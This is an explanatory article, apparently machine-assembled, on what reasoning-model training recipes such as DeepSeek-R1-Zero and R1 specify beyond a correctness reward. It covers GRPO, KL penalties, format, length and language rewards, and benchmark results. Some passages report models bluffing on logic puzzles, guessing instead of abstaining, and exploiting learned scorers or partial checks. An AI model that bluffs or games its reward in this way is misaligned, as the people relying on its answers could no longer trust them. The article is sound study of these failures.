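# What reasoning-model training recipes specify beyond the correctness reward

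## The correctness reward and the other choices in a training recipe

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called the chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Well-known early examples include OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5. Developers first pretrain a base model on an enormous body of text, so that it can continue almost any passage plausibly. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the method's rise between 2024 and 2026 partly to the fact that a computer can check the outcome in many reasoning tasks, so nobody has to rate answers by hand.

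The correctness reward is 1 if a response's final answer matches the known one, or if its program passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. Working recipes for reasoning models contain much more than this reward, though short accounts usually mention nothing else. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists three typical additions: a penalty for drifting away from the base model, selective filtering, and rewards with several components that developers introduce in stages. A supplement is any such choice that affects which behaviour training produces. Supplements and the base model can carry information about the wanted behaviour that the correctness reward lacks. This information is the hidden specification, and the question is how much of a reasoning model's behaviour comes from it.

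### From question to update

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, boil the popular methods down to one loop. Pick a question $x$. Sample $M$ responses from the current model. Check each one. Then fine-tune the model on its own responses, with a weight $w_i$ on each that depends on the checks:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta}{M}\Big(w_1 \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \dots + w_M \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_M \mid x)\Big)$$

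Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to question $x$. The model, seen as a rule that assigns these probabilities, is called the policy. Without the weights, this update would be ordinary supervised learning from worked examples, except that the model wrote the examples.

The correctness reward comes at the end of a response and depends only on the final answer, not on the steps before it. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) treats each token, a word or piece of a word, as a separate action. Every action earns 0 except the last, which earns 1 if the answer is correct. The expected total reward therefore equals the probability that a single sampled response is correct, known as pass@1.

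Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the version of the loop behind DeepSeek-R1 and many later recipes. It samples a group of $G$ responses to one question, collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and gives each response an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, the mean reward is 0.25 and the (population) standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct response gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The update raises the probability of the two correct responses and lowers that of the other six. Every token in a response gets the same value, so if a correct solution includes a mistaken line of reasoning, the update reinforces that too.

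If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. The language-model experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) skips the training step when every advantage in a batch is zero. Only an answer's standing relative to the others matters, so the advantages are the same if a correct answer receives a reward of 10 instead of 1, or a wrong one receives −1 instead of 0.

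*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) works out the general case for 0/1 rewards. If $\hat p$ is the share of the group that is correct, a correct response gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-\hat p)/\hat p}$ and a wrong one gets $-\sqrt{\hat p/(1-\hat p)}$. A lone success among eight gets +2.65. Summing the correct responses' advantages and dividing by the size of the whole group gives $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, and the wrong responses give the same magnitude with the opposite sign. This magnitude is largest when the model succeeds half the time and zero when it always or never succeeds, which is the basic reason to choose training questions by pass rate, the share of sampled responses that are correct. Without the division by the standard deviation, the magnitude would be $\hat p(1-\hat p)$. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) points out that this division makes GRPO a biased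 estimate of the direction that most improves accuracy. It gives very easy and very hard questions more relative weight.

Davis and Recht show that, with this bias, GRPO approximately maximizes the arcsine of the square root of the probability of a correct answer, while the older REINFORCE method maximizes that probability itself. Both functions increase with accuracy, and if the model is flexible enough, both reach their maximum when all the probability is on correct responses. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer GRPO's function, though they acknowledge that the choice may affect the path training takes to that maximum.

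The full objective wraps two safeguards around the advantages. Following *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with the notation changed slightly, training maximises the average over questions of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

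The ratio $\rho_i$ is a response's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio beyond a set range. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a response with a positive advantage stops contributing to the learning signal once its ratio rises above 1.2, and one with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. The formula applies this limit to whole responses, but implementations usually apply it to each token. DeepSeek's researchers say that a tight limit cuts off the learning signal for many tokens, while a loose one can make training unstable.

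The term with $\beta$ is the KL penalty, which penalizes moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a fixed reference model, often the model that training started from. DeepSeek's recipe estimates the distance as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta - \log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta) - 1$, which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The penalty can change the model a little even when every advantage is zero.

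### The reward-is-enough hypothesis

The idea that one simple score might produce elaborate skills is older than reasoning models. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and all its component skills serve a single end, "the maximisation of reward by an agent acting in its environment". They distinguished this from the reward hypothesis, an older conjecture that rewards can represent every goal, because their claim concerns abilities that nobody wrote into the reward. For example, a squirrel that only minimises hunger still has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and keep rivals away from them.

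Their best worked example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. Its reward was 0 until the final move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier Go researchers had formalised openings, shape and endgames as separate problems, but AlphaZero learned to handle all three by maximising wins.

Silver and colleagues separately conjecture that agents that learn by trial and error would in practice reach such abilities in a rich enough environment. They do not guarantee how much experience this takes, and they concede that one can construct environments in which learning fails. They also allow an agent to start with some knowledge, which in an artificial agent comes from its design.

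DeepSeek-R1-Zero made language models look like a test of the 2021 hypothesis from Silver and colleagues that reward is enough. DeepSeek trained it from a base model with little more than a correctness check, so like AlphaZero it received one score at the end and no instruction in method. *DeepSeek-R1* likewise credits "the right incentives" rather than explicit teaching. But the 2021 argument relies heavily on rich environments, and a list of exam questions is a poor substitute for them. The hypothesis also allows any reward, including correctness plus a bonus for tidy formatting, so adding reward terms can't count against it. Reasoning models can instead test the narrower claim that a correctness reward is enough.

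In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) raise a different objection to the hypothesis. They argue against reducing reward to a single number. Reasoning recipes routinely do this because GRPO computes advantages from one total reward per response.

### What "sufficient" can mean

The claim that the correctness reward is sufficient may mean that the reward specifies the wanted behaviour, so that no other behaviour scores as well. It may instead mean that optimising the reward takes a particular starting model to that behaviour with a finite amount of computation. A much stronger claim is that the reward does this without any help from the choice of questions or from what the base model already knew. Evidence for one of these claims is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

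The correctness reward leaves much unspecified. Every correct response scores 1, whether its reasoning is a clear proof or a long mix of English and Chinese that happens to end in the right number. That is fine if the developer wants only right answers, but some rewards also accept wrong ones. In the *Verifier Errors in RLVR* experiment, the task is to produce twelve digits, but the reward checks only the last two, so a response with just those two right gets the same score as a correct one. Even a perfect check gives models an incentive to guess when uncertain, which *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) identifies as a key limitation. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so a guess can only help. Tu and colleagues report that on a set of factual questions, the chat model DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unattempted and DeepSeek-R1 left 81. R1's training pipeline included much besides a correctness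 reward, so this comparison doesn't establish what caused the difference.

A reward can also specify the goal perfectly and still train a model badly. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) tested three rewards on a 0.8-billion-parameter model that answers questions using a search tool. One gave credit only for an exact match with the reference answer, and the other two gave partial credit for overlapping words. When compared at the same point in training, the exact-match reward produced the worst results in all three repeat runs, even on the exact-match score. The paper suggests, but does not establish, that all-or-nothing scoring leaves too little variation among the scores in a group for GRPO to learn from. Results from one small model and one training corpus are also weak evidence about larger models.

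Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show more cleanly that training can fail to find the behavior with the highest reward. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from given rules. Claiming that it follows always earns some reward, even without a valid proof, so the model can bluff when the conclusion does not follow. Claiming that it does not follow earns a larger reward, but only if the model supplies a certificate that a checker accepts.

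In one set of runs, a valid certificate earned about 1.4 times as much reward as the bluff, so honesty had the higher expected reward for any model whose certificates passed more than about 72% of the time. The starting model's certificates passed 66% of the time. When it was trained directly on this reward, its honesty rate fell to between 4% and 15%, then recovered to at most 47% after 160 steps. Bottman and Oblomkov then gave the same starting model a preliminary phase that rewarded only valid certificates, which raised its success rate to 77%, before switching to the original reward. All three of those runs stayed at least 67% honest. These are small models on artificial puzzles, with a reward that deliberately gives credit for unproved claims, but both sets of runs used the same final reward, so the difference in honesty came from the earlier training.

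The correctness reward does not work unaided, because training needs some correct answers to reward. Davis and Recht note that if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, no refinement of the algorithm will make progress. If a model answers a question correctly once in a hundred tries, a group of eight attempts contains at least one correct answer only about 8% of the time. At once in a thousand, the figure is under 1%. Selecting questions of suitable difficulty, or starting from a base model that already solves many of them, therefore supplies part of what the training later seems to create. The size of that part is disputed, and Tu and colleagues describe a field divided over whether this training adds reasoning ability or mostly improves selection among things the base model could already do.

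### Where the supplements act

A recipe can differ from the bare loop in its reward, starting model and prompt, questions, or update rule. The table's last column concerns the optimum, which is the behaviour that scores highest on the complete objective among those the model could learn.

| Where it acts | Supplement | What it is | Can it change the optimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Format reward | Pays for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places | Yes |
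| Reward | Language-consistency reward | Pays for the share of the chain of thought in the target language | Yes |
| Reward | Length penalty | Lowers the score of long responses | Yes |
| Reward | Preference reward | A second model, fitted to comparisons between responses, scores qualities such as helpfulness | Yes |
| Starting model and prompt | Choice of base model | Decides what the policy can do before any reward arrives | Only through a KL penalty |
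| Starting model and prompt | Cold-start data | Worked reasoning examples for fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Only through a KL penalty |
| Starting model and prompt | Prompt template | Fixed text around each question, such as an instruction to reason first | Only through a KL penalty |
| Questions | Difficulty filtering | Chooses or drops questions by the model's pass rate on them | Only if the model cannot master them all |
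| Questions | Curriculum | A planned order of questions or length limits, usually easier to harder or shorter to longer | No, if the last stage uses the full set and length |
| Update rule | Clipping | Limits how far one update may change a token's probability | No |
| Update rule | Advantage scaling and loss averaging | Set how much each question, response and token counts | Only if the model cannot master every question |
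| Update rule | KL penalty | Charges for moving away from a reference model | Yes |

A choice that changes what training finds without changing the optimum can matter more under a correctness reward than in a board game, where it looks like mere engineering because the best strategy stays the same. Any mixture of correct responses earns the same correctness reward, so a huge number of policies are optimal, and they can differ in language, length and style of argument. A supplement that affects only what training finds may determine all three.

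The KL penalty is the odd case in the table, since it looks like a stabiliser and changes the target. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives the best policy for one round of GRPO with the penalty in place. It is the reference model, reweighted:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(A(y)/\beta\big)$$

All correct responses have the same advantage, so their probabilities grow by the same factor and stay in the same proportions as in the reference model. If the reference model wrote nine correct solutions in English for every one in Chinese, the optimal policy keeps that ratio. The penalty therefore implicitly specifies a preference among correct responses, taken from the reference model. Recipes that refresh the reference model during training weaken this effect.

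### Added rewards and the optimum

DeepSeek's format reward is the simplest added term, and the recipe sums it with the accuracy reward at equal weight. If each is worth 0 or 1, a wrong answer inside the required tags ties with a right answer outside them. For a model that can manage both, the two rewards don't conflict, and the format term only narrows the set of responses that tie for the highest reward. But the term also creates a learning signal when correctness provides none. If two of eight wrong responses are correctly tagged, those two again get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, entirely because of the tags.

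Is there a kind of bonus that one can add without any risk to the optimum? Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, answered this for reinforcement learning in general. Choose any function $\Phi$, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, add the bonus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, equal to 1 if later rewards count in full. This bonus never changes which policy is best. It is also the only additive bonus with that guarantee: any other may make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the problem.

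The proof uses a telescoping sum. For a language model, the state is the question plus the text so far, and $\Phi$ might be an estimate of the chance of finishing correctly. Suppose $\Phi$ is 0.2 for the bare question, rises to 0.6 after a good opening, falls to 0.3 after a slip, and counts as 0 once the response is over. With $\gamma = 1$, the bonuses are +0.4, −0.3 and −0.3, which add up to −0.2. The bonuses for any other response to that question also add up to −0.2, because everything cancels except the starting value. Bonuses without this structure can reward the wrong behavior. For example, if an agent gets a bonus for each step towards a goal and no penalty for stepping away, it can collect more reward by going in circles than by reaching the goal.

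In its basic form, GRPO scores whole responses and subtracts the group's mean. A potential-based bonus adds the same total to every response in the group, so the subtraction removes it and the update does not change. The course notes *Reward Shaping* make the related general point that such shaping leaves the advantage function unchanged. Any extra reward term that has an effect in such a recipe must therefore lie outside the 1999 guarantee, as format, language and length terms do.

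A term added to the correctness reward isn't necessarily harmful, but justifying it requires further assumptions. Ayoub and colleagues supply them for a length penalty. They multiply the correctness reward by a discount $\gamma$ slightly below 1 for every reasoning token, so a correct answer gets a smaller reward the longer the reasoning before it. For a finite set of candidate policies and a cap on length, they prove that if the penalty is mild enough ($\gamma$ close enough to 1), the best policy has the highest accuracy available and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful responses.

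A stronger discount can favor a less accurate policy that gives shorter responses. Suppose one policy is always right after 1,000 tokens and another is right 80% of the time after 200. At $\gamma = 0.9999$, the accurate policy has the higher expected reward, about 0.90 to 0.78. At $\gamma = 0.999$, it has the lower one, 0.37 to 0.66. The safe threshold depends on the problem and on what the model can learn, so a developer has to find it by trial. On GSM8K and MATH, two standard collections of math problems, Ayoub and colleagues found settings that shortened responses substantially while pass@1 matched that of the undiscounted run.

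## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: training with little more than a correctness check

In January 2025 DeepSeek released the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero. R1-Zero was a research model with a much simpler training recipe. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a base model to imitate worked responses, and then apply reinforcement learning. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the fine-tuning and applied the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The researchers worried that imitation would narrow what the model tried later, since human-written solutions often leave out explicit reflection and checking. Because R1-Zero wasn't trained on worked examples between pretraining and reinforcement learning, the run comes closer than most to testing the correctness reward by itself.

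### Scores, length and reflection

The best-known result is on AIME 2024, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that pass@1 rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9% at the end. The first version reported a final score of 71.0%. The exam has 30 questions, so the difference is about two questions. Some other scores are the same in both versions, including 95.9% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

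The base model may have memorised AIME questions, because its pretraining text runs to July 2024, months after the contest. DeepSeek removed text that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, about six million documents in mathematics alone, but the researchers concede that this filter misses paraphrases. CNMO 2024, a Chinese olympiad, provides better evidence because it took place after the cutoff. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, while DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built from the same base by more conventional means, scored 43.2%. Memorised questions therefore can't explain most of the gain. A smaller worry is that DeepSeek used AIME as its main validation set when trying out base models, so the researchers made some of their choices using the same test they used for the headline result.

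The model's behaviour changed along with its scores. Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model increasingly went back over its own steps, although the reward had no term for either. In the passage that DeepSeek calls the "aha moment", an intermediate version of R1-Zero is partway through solving an equation with nested square roots when it writes "wait" three times and starts again.

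To track rechecking during training, DeepSeek's researchers counted ten words that often signal it, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait". The count rose five- to seven-fold over the run. This is weaker evidence of rechecking than it seems, because the list includes ordinary words like "but", and longer responses contain more words of every kind. The change in "wait" was more distinctive: it was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

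### What the recipe specified besides correctness

The introduction to the revised paper describes the reward as "solely" a matter of whether the final answer matches the known one. The paper's own reward equation has two terms:

$$R_{\text{rule}} = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward has two equally weighted terms, one for accuracy and one for format. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* gives the same simplified account as the introduction, in which the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The introduction is right that neither term scores the content of the reasoning. But the format term rewards the model for producing a marked-off reasoning section, which is already an instruction about how to respond.

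The accuracy reward also depends partly on formatting. For math problems with a definite result, the model must put its final answer in a specified place, such as a box, so that a program can find it. A correct answer elsewhere presumably earns nothing. For programming problems, a compiler runs the code against test cases. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network to score R1-Zero's responses because its researchers found that a model may learn to exploit such a scorer during large-scale training.

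#### The prompt template

DeepSeek placed each of R1-Zero's training questions inside a template that describes a conversation between a user and an assistant. In the template's description, the assistant first reasons and then answers, with each part inside its own pair of tags. The plausible continuation of this text is reasoning followed by an answer, so the template prompts for a chain of thought before the reward has had any effect.

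DeepSeek's researchers deliberately did not tell the model to reflect or to use any particular strategy, because they wanted to see what it would develop without such instructions. That makes the growth in rechecking more interesting. The prompt did tell the model to reason before answering, however, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside analysis of the models, rightly says that the prompt "constrains" R1-Zero to a particular reasoning format.

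#### The questions

*Thoughtology* also describes the training questions as coming from "unknown sources". The revised paper lists about 26,000 math problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug-fixing tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, all in Chinese or English. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

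This omission follows directly from the choice of reward. On a math problem, R1-Zero gets credit for the final number or expression but not for an argument that a reader could check line by line. Training therefore does little to encourage such an argument, except where careful argument happens to produce more right answers.

The multiple-choice questions have a different weakness, which is that some of their learning signal rewards lucky guesses. Each question has four to eight options, so a blind guess is right between 12.5% and 25% of the time. DeepSeek samples 16 responses per question, and even with eight options, at least one of 16 blind guesses is right about 88% of the time. These questions can therefore supply a learning signal from the first step of training, even if the model is only guessing.

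#### The KL penalty

DeepSeek set the KL coefficient $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. A coefficient this small barely limits how far training moves the policy towards correct answers, because the formula for the best policy under the penalty has an exponent in which the advantage is divided by $\beta$. In the earlier example of two correct responses out of eight, the correct and wrong advantages differ by about 2.3, so the exponents differ by about 2,300. DeepSeek's researchers say that the policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability.

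Where the algorithm applies the KL penalty may matter more than the penalty's size. PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token. DeepSeek's researchers suspect that this discourages long responses, because each extra token can add to the total penalty. GRPO puts the penalty in the training loss instead. If they are right, this change helped R1-Zero produce long chains of thought.

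#### The length limit

DeepSeek limited responses to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps, then doubled the limit to 65,536. Both the score and the average response length jumped after the change. A response that hits the limit before reaching an answer leaves the checker no answer to match, so the limit acts as a severe length penalty on questions that need long reasoning. Raising it allows longer reasoning to earn the correctness reward.

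The first version of the paper described the model's longer thinking as an intrinsic development and denied that it came from "external adjustments", but doubling the length limit is an external adjustment. The doubling also happened close to when the model's use of "wait" began to spike, which DeepSeek's researchers interpret as the model learning a form of reflection at a particular stage of training. The higher limit may have contributed to the spikes, but the timing alone isn't enough to tell whether it did. The higher limit doesn't explain the earlier growth in length, which happened under the old one.

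All of these settings were used together in one run, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed. For example, the KL coefficient might have made no difference. R1-Zero does show that a model can reach high scores without worked examples, a learned reward model or any reward for individual reasoning steps.

### What the base model brought

*Thoughtology* summarises R1-Zero as evidence that strong reasoning can come "purely from pre-training followed by reinforcement learning". That pre-training was extensive. DeepSeek trained the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, with a substantial share of mathematics and code. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for any one token.

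DeepSeek's researchers say that this text exposed the base model to "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". They say this exposure enables the model to generate plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning then identifies and strengthens the good ones. They also say that the model "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies" when it has the right incentives. These statements seem to conflict, but both can be true if the model assembles new strategies from familiar pieces. Still, the explanation about candidate solutions attributes much more of the model's ability to pretraining.

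The starting score of 15.6% supports that account. If the model answers a question correctly at that rate, it has about a 93% chance of getting it right at least once in 16 attempts. Many questions would have been much harder than the average, but the model was clearly producing some correct answers to reward from the beginning.

The base model may have acquired knowledge indirectly from OpenAI's models. The researchers found that some of the web pages used in pretraining contained a significant number of answers written by those models. DeepSeek says it used only ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data in the final phase of pretraining. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek told the paper's referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

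Outsiders can't check much of this, because DeepSeek has not published the training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI developers on disclosure, gives the company a 0 on whether it explains how it acquires data. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who peer-reviewed the paper, told Science News that it is too early to draw conclusions about what goes on inside DeepSeek's models.

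#### Models that failed to improve

DeepSeek's early failures are the most direct evidence that the base model matters. The researchers first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their responses got longer but tended to be repetitive, and the extra length did not make the reasoning more accurate. When DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters, scores rose substantially.

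DeepSeek's researchers conclude that reinforcement learning from a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity, and they recommend large models for testing the method. Size is a plausible reason why the small models did worse, but the models presumably also differed in training data, and the recipe may have been less mature when DeepSeek tried the small ones.

Another DeepSeek experiment shows that this kind of training can work on a model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a math-focused model from Alibaba's Qwen family, for about 10,000 update steps without worked examples. The resulting model, Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero, scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruct version, which Qwen had trained by conventional means to follow instructions. On AIME 2025, which took place after Qwen2-Math-7B came out, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%.

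DeepSeek chose this model because it came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, so its pretraining text could not have included reasoning collected from o1. This answers the strongest version of the copying objection, that reinforcement learning merely brings out reasoning the base model had learned from an earlier reasoning model. The pretraining text could still have included worked solutions by people or ordinary chat models, and probably included many, since the model is math-focused. The comparison with the instruct version also doesn't show how much reinforcement learning improved the model, because it omits the base model's score before that training.

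Together with the early failures, this result suggests that a model's preparation matters as well as its size. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) found that the same approach improved a diverse set of other base models, and that the results depended on the reward design, the difficulty of the questions and the models' existing abilities.

### Learning from rewards and learning from R1's outputs

DeepSeek also compared reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a smaller model learns by imitating a stronger one's outputs. It started with two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, another Qwen base model. DeepSeek trained one copy with reinforcement learning on math, programming and science questions for more than 10,000 steps, using the same KL coefficient as R1-Zero and no worked examples. It fine-tuned the other copy on about 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. About 600,000 of these were reasoning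 examples that DeepSeek had sampled from an intermediate version of R1, keeping only the correct responses.

| Test | Reinforcement learning (Qwen2.5-32B-Zero) | Fine-tuning on R1's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The 72.6% score shows that a model of this size can represent reasoning good enough to solve most of AIME. The other run did not reach that level, even though the correctness reward would have given credit for every one of those correct answers. The reward specified the goal equally well for both models, so its shortcoming here was that it guided the search poorly.

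Part of the reason may be that the model learns little from each response under reinforcement learning. At 512 responses per step, 10,000 steps produce about 5 million responses, and the correctness reward only marks each one right or wrong. The distillation examples average about 5,400 tokens and total roughly 4.3 billion, and the model is trained to predict each token. The two quantities aren't directly comparable, since many of those tokens are predictable. Still, the model can learn from a worked example how to set up a problem, when to check a step and when to stop, while with only the reward it has to discover all of this by trial.

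Small models benefit from such examples too. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter math model from the Qwen family on the same data, and it reached 28.9% on AIME 2024, above Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero's 22.3%. The base models come from different Qwen generations, so the comparison is loose. Still, the result makes it less likely that the early 7- and 16-billion-parameter models failed because they were too small for useful long reasoning. They may instead have been unable to discover it from rewards.

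Distillation does not show that worked examples can replace reinforcement learning altogether, because the examples came from R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning on the 671-billion-parameter model. Training R1-Zero alone, which supplied some of the starting material for R1, took 512 GPUs about 198 hours. DeepSeek's researchers recommend distillation as the economical choice for smaller models, but they expect that advancing beyond human intelligence may still need stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

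### What the run did not deliver

R1-Zero's weaknesses are easiest to see in a comparison with DeepSeek-V3. Both started from the same base model, but DeepSeek-V3 went through conventional fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to become a general chat model.

| Test | What it measures | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition math | 39.2% | 77.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.1% | 75.8% |
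| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | 36.2% | 50.0% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Edits to existing code | 49.6% | 12.2% |
| IF-Eval | Explicit instructions about form | 86.1% | 46.6% |
| ArenaHard | Open-ended requests, with a GPT-4 model as judge | 85.5% | 53.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Writing and general questions, with a GPT-4 model as judge | 70.0% | 24.7% |

R1-Zero is ahead of DeepSeek-V3 on questions with short, checkable answers and on contest programming, but far behind on general writing and following instructions. Part of the second gap exists only because R1-Zero lacks training that DeepSeek-V3 had received. But R1-Zero also appears to have lost some ability to follow instructions, since DeepSeek-V3-Base scored higher on IF-Eval (58.6%) before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero was not rewarded for obeying requests such as writing fewer than four sentences, and the small KL penalty did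 not preserve that ability.

The AlpacaEval score may exaggerate the problem because the judge saw only the part of each response that came after the reasoning. On the reasoning questions that DeepSeek later reused to make training examples, that part of R1-Zero's responses contained only the answer. If R1-Zero was equally terse on requests for writing or advice, that would have lowered its score, though users would have disliked the terseness too.

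DeepSeek also reports that R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages. The researchers suggest that the mixing comes from the base model, whose pretraining text was mostly Chinese and English. The correctness reward gave R1-Zero no direct incentive to keep to one language. For R1, DeepSeek added worked examples and a language reward to encourage this, and used preference models to improve its general responses.

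## DeepSeek-R1: worked examples, a language reward and preference models

DeepSeek built R1 to fix R1-Zero's poor readability and its weakness on requests without a checkable answer. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a four-stage pipeline that alternates between imitating worked examples and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek calls the intermediate models from the first three stages Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

| Stage | Starting model | Training | Result |
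|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start fine-tuning | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Imitation of thousands of rewritten R1-Zero solutions | Dev1 |
| First reinforcement learning stage | Dev1 | Rule-based rewards plus a language reward | Dev2 |
| Second fine-tuning | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Imitation of about 800,000 examples, most of them sampled from Dev2 | Dev3 |
| Second reinforcement learning stage | Dev3 | Rule-based and language rewards, with preference models near the end | R1 |

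DeepSeek started the second round of fine-tuning from the base model, so Dev3 did not inherit Dev2's parameters. The effects of the first two stages therefore reached R1 only through the text examples that Dev2 generated.

### How DeepSeek made the cold-start examples

DeepSeek collected thousands of reasoning questions and sampled several R1-Zero responses to each. It kept responses with a correct final answer and a readable format, and filtered out those that contained repetition or mixed languages. Human annotators then rewrote reasoning from these responses in a more natural, conversational style. DeepSeek prompted a language model with these rewrites as examples to convert more of the data in the same way, and people checked the results again.

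The chat model DeepSeek-V3 did much of the cleanup. It translated the reasoning into the language of the question and added a clean solution after it, since R1-Zero usually gave only the final answer. The prompt for this step required V3 to stay faithful to the original reasoning and add no new steps. V3 also wrote short responses to trivial questions such as "1 + 1 = ?", which taught R1 that some questions need very little thought.

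The programming examples took more work because the contest sites do not publish their original test cases. DeepSeek gathered 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, and had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generated candidate tests. It then used people's past submissions to choose the tests that would define a correct program, discarding those that correct submissions failed and keeping those that exposed incorrect ones.

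DeepSeek's researchers say that their motive for the cold-start data was "primarily product-driven". Users tend to find reasoning more intuitive and engaging when it reads like a person's own thoughts. R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". The researchers acknowledge that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and they attribute R1's vivid reasoning mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" rather than to human-like intelligence.

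DeepSeek also preferred examples that begin by working out what the problem requires and then reason in detail, with reflection and verification. Nobody asked R1-Zero to recheck its work, so the growth of rechecking in that run is at least some evidence of what a correctness reward can produce. But R1 imitated examples that DeepSeek had chosen partly because they contained rechecking, so when R1 verifies a step, it may be following those examples.

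DeepSeek's researchers chose to rewrite the reasoning for readability, but they concede that this could have a drawback. They say that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond "the limitations of current human priors", which is close to their original argument for skipping worked examples.

### The language reward

The first reinforcement learning stage kept most of R1-Zero's settings. DeepSeek set the clipping limit $\varepsilon$ to 10, which is very loose. By the published formula, a response with a positive advantage contributes to the learning signal until its probability has grown elevenfold. A response with a negative advantage is never clipped, because the lower bound is −9 and the probability ratio cannot be negative.

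The main addition was a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

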